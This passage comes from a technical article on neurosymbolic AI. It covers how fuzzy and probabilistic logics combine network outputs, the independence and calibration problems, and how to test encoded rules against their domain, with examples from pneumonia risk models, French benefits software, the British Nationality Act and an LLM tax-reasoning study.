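The arithmetic can also favour the shortcut in which a network satisfies an if-then rule by making its condition false. In product logic, "if $a$ then $b$", read as "not $a$, or $b$", has the value $1 - a + ab$. For the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 upside down, with $a = 0.7$ for the 9 and $b = 0.1$ for the 6, this value is 0.37. A small increase in $b$ raises it by 0.7 times the change, and a small decrease in $a$ raises it by 0.9 times the change, so training pushes the value for the 9 down harder than it pushes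 the value for the 6 up.

This may help explain the Logic Tensor Network's result on this rule in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. The network avoided classifying upside-down 6s as 9s in 99.6 per cent of cases but recognized only 7.8 per cent of the 6s. Its accuracy over all digits was 60.5 per cent, compared with 88.4 per cent for a network trained without the rule.

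The values that maximize a fuzzy score may not correspond to any true-or-false solution. The statement "$p$ if and only if not $p$" is a contradiction, and its probability is 0 because no possible world satisfies it. In Łukasiewicz logic, "$a$ if and only if $b$" has the value $1 - |a-b|$, so the contradiction is completely true at $p = 0.5$. Consistent rules can also be satisfied by intermediate values. If exactly one of two symbols should be true, setting both to 0.5 satisfies the Łukasiewicz rules perfectly, so training does not push the network to make one true and the other false. Developers should therefore round the symbols to true or false after training and check every rule again.

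The formulas also differ in how well networks learn from them. When "and" combines the values 0.7 and 0.2, training with product logic corrects both symbols, Gödel logic corrects only the one with the smaller value, and Łukasiewicz logic corrects neither, because the values add up to less than 1. Takemura and Inoue compared the three on adding handwritten digits. Networks trained with the product recognized 91.7 per cent of the digits, against 87.5 per cent for Łukasiewicz and 82.9 per cent for Gödel. The rules were short and the labels informative, so the ranking may not hold for longer rules. It also doesn't show that the product gives the right probability after training.

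### The debate over independence

Most probabilistic systems use one network output per symbol and multiply them, which treats the symbols as independent given the image. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, criticized this with the example of a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. If the outputs are $r$ and $g$, the probability of obeying the constraint is

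$$1 - rg$$

The probability of satisfying the constraint reaches 1 only if $r$ or $g$ is 0. To satisfy it perfectly, the network has to rule out red or green without evidence, so it can't express that the light is equally likely to be either. This has been proved to hold generally, because independent outputs satisfy a constraint perfectly only if they fix enough symbols to guarantee it, whatever values the other symbols take.

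In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) replied that the problem came from training only on examples that obey the constraint. They represented each light with a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off. When the training data included forbidden pairs, with both lights on, two independent networks learned the digits almost perfectly. Without those pairs, the networks reported both lights as off for every image. A single network that chose among all four combinations did worse than the independent pair, because it gave most of the probability to the same combination for every permitted image.

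The forbidden pairs remove the ambiguity by revealing what a 1 looks like. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) therefore tested XOR, where reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gives the correct outputs. All 20 of their independent models learned the correct outputs, but 11 learned the swapped digits. An independent model also can't express uncertainty between the two readings, because giving each digit a probability of 0.5 would make both outputs equally likely.

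A joint model assigns probabilities to whole combinations of symbols, so it can split the probability between (0, 1) and (1, 0) and still assign a probability of 1 to the digits being different. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On XOR, this error was 55 percentage points for independent models and 6.6 for a joint model trained with a loss that spreads probability over all acceptable combinations.

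The joint model needed that loss, and the loss has a cost. The researchers also tested an autoregressive model, which predicts one symbol at a time and takes the earlier ones into account:

| Model and loss | Traffic lights: digit accuracy | Traffic lights: calibration error | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9 | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, semantic loss | 99.9 | 0.1 | 55.0 |
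| Autoregressive, spreading loss | 88.8 | 15.0 | 10.2 |

The researchers conclude that a well-designed autoregressive model can handle both tasks, but it performed best on each with a different loss. A developer would need to know whether the task allows shortcuts before choosing a loss.

Marra and colleagues call independence "a modelling choice", and note that a program can make symbols depend on each other through a shared cause. For the red blur, the network could choose one of three values for a single object: a person with probability 0.7, a light with 0.2, or neither with 0.1. Two rules then define the symbols:

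```
pedestrian :- object(person).
red_light :- object(light).
```

The program derives `stop` with probability 0.9 because the two cases can't overlap. This example counters the claim that such languages can't express dependence. As Marra and colleagues acknowledge, the criticism still applies to the many systems whose developers leave the symbols independent.

### Probabilities that a trace should not print

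Suppose a trace for the original image prints 0.7 for `pedestrian`, 0.2 for `red_light` and 0.76 for `stop`. A reader will take the first number to mean that 70 per cent of images with this score contain a pedestrian. The network is *calibrated* if every score matches the actual frequency in this way. If only half of those images contain a pedestrian, and only a tenth of images with a score of 0.2 for `red_light` contain a red light, the probability of `stop` under independence is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.55. The trace calculates 0.76 correctly from the network's two scores, but the result is too high because both scores are too high.

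Small errors in the network's probabilities grow in long rules. If a rule has ten independent conditions and the network gives each a probability of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.90, the trace shows 0.60 for a conclusion whose probability is 0.35.

Calibration errors can be large. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) measured them for symbols in real dashcam images. The error was 38.9 percentage points for DeepProbLog with independent symbols, 18.9 for their diffusion model and 16.0 for the BEARS ensemble. DeepProbLog had the highest score for actions, 63.7 against 61.7 and 60.8, so a developer who compared only the action scores would have chosen the system with the least reliable symbol probabilities.

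An engineer can correct the scores by grouping images with similar scores and replacing each score with the share of images in its group where the symbol is true. This requires images labelled for the symbol. It can't repair a shortcut, so if `red_light` also fires for pedestrians, recalibration only lowers its score. Until someone has checked the calibration, the engineer should label these numbers as network scores in a trace.

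### Choosing and testing a formula

The engineer should first ask whether a value of 0.7 is a degree or a probability. If it is the degree of a vague property, such as how near a pedestrian is, the combined value should match people's judgements of the same scenes. If it is a probability, the combined value should match how often the combined statement is true.

Suppose the network is calibrated and the engineer labels 1,000 held-out images that it scored near 0.7 for a pedestrian and 0.2 for a red light. Of these, 700 contain a pedestrian, 200 contain a red light and 60 contain both. The car should therefore stop in 700 + 200 − 60 = 840 images, or 84 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. The maximum gives 70 per cent, assuming independence gives 76 and the bounded sum gives 90, all outside that margin. The engineer could use the measured overlap instead, or add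 a shared cause to the program. With only 100 images, the margin would be about 7 points, and the bounded sum would fall within it.

Most test sets have few images with any particular pair of scores. To compare formulas on the whole set, the engineer can calculate the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability $\hat{p}_i$ and the correct answer $y_i$, which is 1 if the car should stop and 0 if not:

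$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The engineer should choose the formula and threshold using one set of images, then measure the result on another. A lower result is better. The images should include scenes where the symbols are likely to be linked, such as fog that hides pedestrians and lights together. The engineer should test both "or" rules and "and" rules, because a formula that works for one may fail for the other.

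If nobody can measure the overlap, the engineer can use the limits, and print them in the trace:

```
stop                % 0.76 if independent, otherwise 0.70 to 0.90
    pedestrian      % 0.70, by the first rule
    red_light       % 0.20, by the second rule
```

Comparing the upper limit with the threshold is the cautious way to decide whether to stop, but it becomes impractical with many symbols. If ten possible hazards each have a probability of 0.1, the upper limit on the probability that at least one is real is 1, compared with 0.65 under independence. A car that relied on the upper limit would therefore stop even though each hazard was unlikely.

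## Testing the rules against the domain

Even if a program makes the decision, receives correct symbols and combines them properly, it can reach a bad conclusion because one of its rules is wrong about the field. How a rule goes wrong depends largely on where it came from. A rule learned from data may reflect an association rather than a reason. Experts who write rules tend to leave out exceptions. Programmers who encode a law have to settle questions that its text leaves open.

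### A learned rule about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one algorithm learned this rule:

```
lower_risk :- asthma.
```

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

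The rule was faithful, because the model used it to make predictions, and it correctly described who died under the care that hospitals were giving. It misled anyone who used it to decide what care to give. If $t$ stands for the treatment, the death rate in the records is

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \sum_t P(t \mid \text{asthma})\, P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, t)$$

Suppose 95 per cent of patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 5 per cent of them die, and 25 per cent of the other patients with asthma die. The overall death rate for patients with asthma is then (0.95 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.25) = 6 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for all patients in one of the project's datasets. The rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of death would pass any accuracy test on records from the same hospitals. But if hospitals followed it and sent these patients home,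 their death rate could rise to 25 per cent.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem but couldn't tell which other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, which uses a weighted sum of the patient's features. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing the weight on asthma.

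Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that adds up a separate, visible score for each feature and for a few pairs of features. It gave negative scores to asthma, as before, and to chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s algorithm had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those patterns, though the neural network had probably learned them too. Reading a set of rules can therefore miss faults that the network learned but the rules don't contain.

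An expert can delete or reverse a misleading score. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, and collecting better data would mean withholding intensive care from some patients, which is usually unethical.

### An exception that a programmer missed

French family benefits depend partly on a household's income, but the income cap doesn't apply to families with one child in overseas territories. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) found that OpenFisca, the software behind an official benefits simulator, left out this exception. For an overseas family with one child and an income above the cap, a trace from a program with this omission would cite the correct income and cap but reach the wrong result.

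The researchers had written their own version of the rules, and its results matched the simulator's on the test cases they tried. They found the missing exception only when they read OpenFisca's code closely. Its developers then corrected the error.

### What the British Nationality Act left open

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes an early attempt to turn a whole statute into rules. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The full program has about 500 rules.

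Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled there. Section 1(2) covers newborn infants whom somebody finds abandoned in the country. The law treats them as meeting those conditions "unless the contrary is shown". A simplified version of the program's rule is:

```
citizen :- found_abandoned_in_uk,
    not born_abroad, not born_before_act,
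    not parents_ruled_out.
parents_ruled_out :- father_unqualified, mother_unqualified.
```

The second rule took the most thought. Sergot and colleagues required positive evidence against both parents before ruling them out. With `parents_ruled_out :- not qualified_parent.` instead, the program would rule out the parents whenever nobody knew who they were, because it couldn't derive `qualified_parent`. It would then deny the infant citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act intends.

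They also had to make several other choices:

| Question | What the program assumes |
|---|---|
| When does the infant become a citizen? | On the day somebody finds it, since the date of birth is usually unknown |
| What shows that the parents don't qualify? | Both are known, and neither was a citizen or settled in the country |
| Who decides whether a known parent qualifies? | The user, because working it out from the Act would take too many rules |
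| What if somebody identifies the parents later? | The program withdraws citizenship if neither parent qualifies, although the Act has no provision for this |

The choice of date departs from the text of the Act, which treats the infant as if it met the conditions of section 1(1) and so suggests citizenship from birth. Sergot and colleagues call their version a reasonable approximation, and it would be easy to change.

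Early drafts also omitted exceptions. Section 48 covers children whose parent died before they were born. Section 50 counts a man as the father only of his legitimate children, and section 47 lets children become legitimate when their parents marry. The programmers had treated parenthood as permanent, so they had to add a date to every rule that mentioned a parent.

### Language models and tax law

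Once people have agreed on a translation of a statute, a language model can apply it to individual cases. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested this on 100 invented households whose tax depended on nine sections of the US tax code. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar.

In the simplest design, a model read the statutes and the case and calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated both into Prolog, and an ordinary Prolog engine calculated the tax. In the third, the engine used a human-written translation of the statutes, and the model translated only the facts of the case, with five similar cases as examples. If a Prolog program failed to run within ten seconds, the system gave no answer. Some versions also made two attempts and answered only if both attempts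 agreed.

The researchers estimated what each system's mistakes would cost. If the true tax is $y$ and the system's answer is $\hat{y}$, the cost of a case is

$$\begin{cases} \hat{y} - y & \text{if the answer is too high} \\ 0.2\,(y - \hat{y}) & \text{if it is too low by more than } \max(\$5{,}000,\ 0.1y) \\ \$270 & \text{if the system gives no answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 20 per cent is the US penalty for a substantial understatement, and $270 is what the average American spends to file a tax return. If the true tax is $20,000, an answer of $21,000 costs $1,000 and an answer of $10,000 costs $2,000. An answer of $16,000 is wrong by $4,000 but costs nothing.

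| Model | What it did | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Calculated the tax | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3 | Translated statutes and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5 | Calculated the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 | Translated statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | Translated facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | Translated facts only, twice | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
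| GPT-5 | Translated facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5 | Translated facts only, twice | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

Using Prolog reduced the cost for both o3 and GPT-5, although GPT-5 gave fewer right answers when it had to translate the statutes too. The number of errors is a poor guide to their cost. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each translated the facts once, both left five cases unanswered, which added $13.50 to each model's average cost. Wrong answers account for the rest of each average, with $234.49 from GPT-4.1's eight and only $2.28 from GPT-5's nine. A few large mistakes can make up most of an average, so GPT-4.1's has a margin of error of about $342.

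Making GPT-5 translate the facts twice cut its wrong answers from nine to six, but the remaining errors still cost $2.28 per case. The extra unanswered cases added $13.50. (The paper's text attributes the lowest cost, $15.78, to the version with two attempts. The table must be right, because ten unanswered cases alone would cost $27 on average.)

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But even a perfect score would not show that the rules fit real tax law. The test uses statutes edited to remove ambiguity and takes the correct answers from its own Prolog translation. If a section was mistranslated, a model would lose marks for interpreting it correctly.

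### Writing the assumptions beside each rule

The first test is to list each rule's assumptions where a domain expert will see them. For the asthma rule, the list would include the fact that the records come from hospitals that sent asthma patients to intensive care. For the abandoned infant, it would include the chosen date of citizenship and the reason for choosing it.

Catala, the programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed for tax and benefit law, makes this easier. Programmers copy a paragraph of the statute into the file and write its code directly below, usually with a lawyer beside them. In French government agencies, by contrast, lawyers write a separate specification, and programmers often work from that without returning to the statute.

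The language also follows the way laws state exceptions. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. In simplified Catala:

```
definition cap equals $250,000

exception definition cap
  under condition couple_qualifies
  consequence equals $500,000
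```

A qualifying couple with a gain of $400,000 therefore adds nothing to its taxable income, while a single owner with the same gain must add $150,000. The word `exception` gives the second definition priority. Without it, both definitions would apply to the couple, and the program would stop with an error.

Writing the code also required the programmers to make other assumptions explicit. Section 121 requires two years of ownership and two years of residence. The programmers had to specify that a year means 365 days, a definition they took from a tax regulation, and that the two periods need not overlap.

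People can miss errors when they check code by reading it beside the law. Merigoux and colleagues took part of their Section 121 program, changed one comparison from "at most" to "at least", and showed it to 18 French law students with no programming experience. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The students had known the language for less than two hours and were reading foreign law, so experienced tax lawyers might do better.

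### Running cases with agreed answers

The next test needs cases whose answers experts have agreed on before seeing the program's output. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, use a simplified income tax that makes a good example. The normal rate is 20 per cent of a household's income. Households with an income of at most $10,000 pay 10 per cent, and households with three or more children pay 15 per cent. Suppose a programmer writes:

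```
rate_15 :- large_family.
rate_10 :- low_income, not large_family.
rate_20 :- not low_income, not large_family.
```

Tax lawyers then work out four cases by hand:

| Income | Children | Lawyers' answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $100,000 | 3 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $8,000 | 0 | $800 | $800 |
| $8,000 | 3 | $800 | $1,200 |

The first three cases test every rule, and the program passes them all. The fault appears only when a household qualifies for both exceptions. The law doesn't specify which rate then applies, and the programmer chose 15 per cent, perhaps without noticing there was a choice. The lawyers reason that the rate for large families is meant as a tax break, so it shouldn't raise the tax of a household that already pays 10 per cent.

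The repair is to reverse the priority:

```
rate_10 :- low_income.
rate_15 :- large_family, not low_income.
rate_20 :- not low_income, not large_family.
```

The household with $8,000 and three children now pays $800, and the other answers stay the same. The lawyers' reason belongs in a note beside the rule, because a court might disagree with it.

Test cases should also include the exact limits, here an income of $10,000 and a family of three children, where a programmer can easily confuse "less than" with "at most". Ten exceptions give 1,024 combinations, too many to work out by hand.

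### Checking what should happen when an input changes

Experts can often predict how an answer should change without calculating the answer itself. For the tax, they might require that another child never raises the bill. The original program breaks this requirement, since a household with $8,000 pays $800 with two children and $1,200 with three. An engineer can run this check on thousands of invented households without asking the lawyers for new answers.

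A similar check would have caught the asthma rule. If adding a dangerous illness to a patient's record lowers the predicted risk, a doctor should look at the rule. The check would also flag the scores for chronic lung disease and chest pain.

A failed check can also reveal a problem in the law itself. Suppose the experts require that earning more never leaves a household with less money. A household without children keeps $9,000 after tax if it earns $10,000, but only $8,080 if it earns $10,100. It has to earn $11,250 to keep $9,000 again. The repaired program applies the law correctly here, so the engineer should report the problem to the people who write the law and not change the rule.

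The relation that a test requires between results may also be wrong. Under the British Nationality Act, swapping the parents' details could change the result, because section 50 didn't count a man as the father of his illegitimate children. A programmer might miss this, because section 1(1) refers to a "father or mother", and require the result to stay the same. Experts therefore need to approve the relations as well as the cases.

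### Having a solver search for bad cases

A solver can search for inputs that break a relation. For the rule about children, let $T(x, n)$ be the tax on income $x$ with $n$ children. The engineer asks whether there are values for which

$$T(x,\, n+1) > T(x,\, n)$$

For the original program, the solver could return an income of $8,000 and two children. For the repaired program it finds no solution, which proves that the relation holds for every income and number of children.

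A solver can generate cases for experts to judge even if nobody has written down a relation. CUTECat, which Goutagny and colleagues built for Catala programs, runs a program on one household and records the conditions that determined its path through the rules. It then reverses one condition and uses the solver to find a household that meets the new set. Starting from a household with a high income and no children, it can generate one with a low income, then one with a low income and three children.

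The tool reports a conflict for that last household if the Catala program gives neither exception priority. If the programmer has given priority to the wrong exception, the tool still produces the household but reports no conflict, so somebody has to notice that $1,200 is the wrong answer.

CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours of computing time for a program that implements the French housing benefit and has 19,655 lines, including the text of the law. A lawyer would need more than 3,000 hours to check them at one minute per case. An engineer could check the cases against the agreed relations, then show experts the failures and a sample of the rest.

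CUTECat tries to choose round amounts, such as $11,000 instead of $10,000.01, because people can check them more easily. This preference may avoid cases at the exact limits, so the engineer should add them. The tool also only partly supports dates and lists, so it can miss faults that depend on, for example, a child's birthday.

### Repeating the tests

A rule that passed testing can become wrong when the law changes. According to the official consolidated text of the *British Nationality Act 1981*, another Act extended it in 1983, the year Sadri translated it. The text's editors also warn that they have not yet added some later changes, so a programmer who works only from that text could miss an amendment.

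After each change, the engineer should rerun all the old cases and ask experts about every answer that differs. Suppose lawmakers raise the limit for the 10 per cent rate from $10,000 to $12,000. A person with no children and an income of $11,000 should then owe $1,100 instead of $2,200, while the tax on an income of $8,000 should stay the same. Any other change may be unintended. Sergot and colleagues found that once their program had hundreds of rules, it was largely a matter of luck whether a small amendment was easy to make.

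The setting can also change while the rules stay the same. If hospitals stopped sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, the asthma rule would become wrong even as a prediction. Using a program for a new purpose also changes the setting, as with the ambulance that reused a car's symbols. The tests need repeating in both cases.

### Does encoding a law freeze its meaning?

Critics of encoding argue that it fixes one interpretation of a law. A court can interpret an unclear phrase in light of a new case, but a program applies the programmer's reading to everyone until somebody changes the program. If the tax program gave priority to the wrong exception, it could overcharge thousands of poor families before one of them challenged the result. The people who chose that reading may have had no legal authority to do so. Catala's own manual warns that automating a law is "not neutral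 for the Rule of Law" and urges caution with anything other than taxes and social benefits.

Research on existing systems supports part of this criticism. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes how researchers without access to the French government's housing-benefit code rebuilt the calculation and discussed it with the officials who write the rules. They identified three types of small choices that had gone unnoticed. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies and behind-the-scenes decisions in an algorithm for profiling people under Polish labour-market policy.

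Supporters reply that officials have to interpret the law anyway, and that writing it as code exposes their choices. Sergot and colleagues argue that translating a law into logic helps find ambiguities, and that lawmakers could test a draft this way before it takes effect. While translating the Act, they found that it had no provision for identifying an abandoned infant's parents later. A caseworker might have made the same choices about the infant without recording them.

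The reply is convincing only if people outside the agency can read the code and get it changed. Merigoux and colleagues could find the missing overseas exception because OpenFisca's code is public. The researchers who studied housing benefits had to rebuild the program before they could examine the choices coded into it, and a family disputing a payment could hardly do the same.

A program can also leave some questions to people. The British Nationality Act requires "good character" in some cases without defining it, so Sergot and colleagues let their program give conditional answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. An official or a court must then decide whether he is. Conditional answers don't work for every choice. A tax program has to set a definite tax for the family with $8,000 and three children, but it can print the disputed priority in the trace so that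 the family knows what to appeal.
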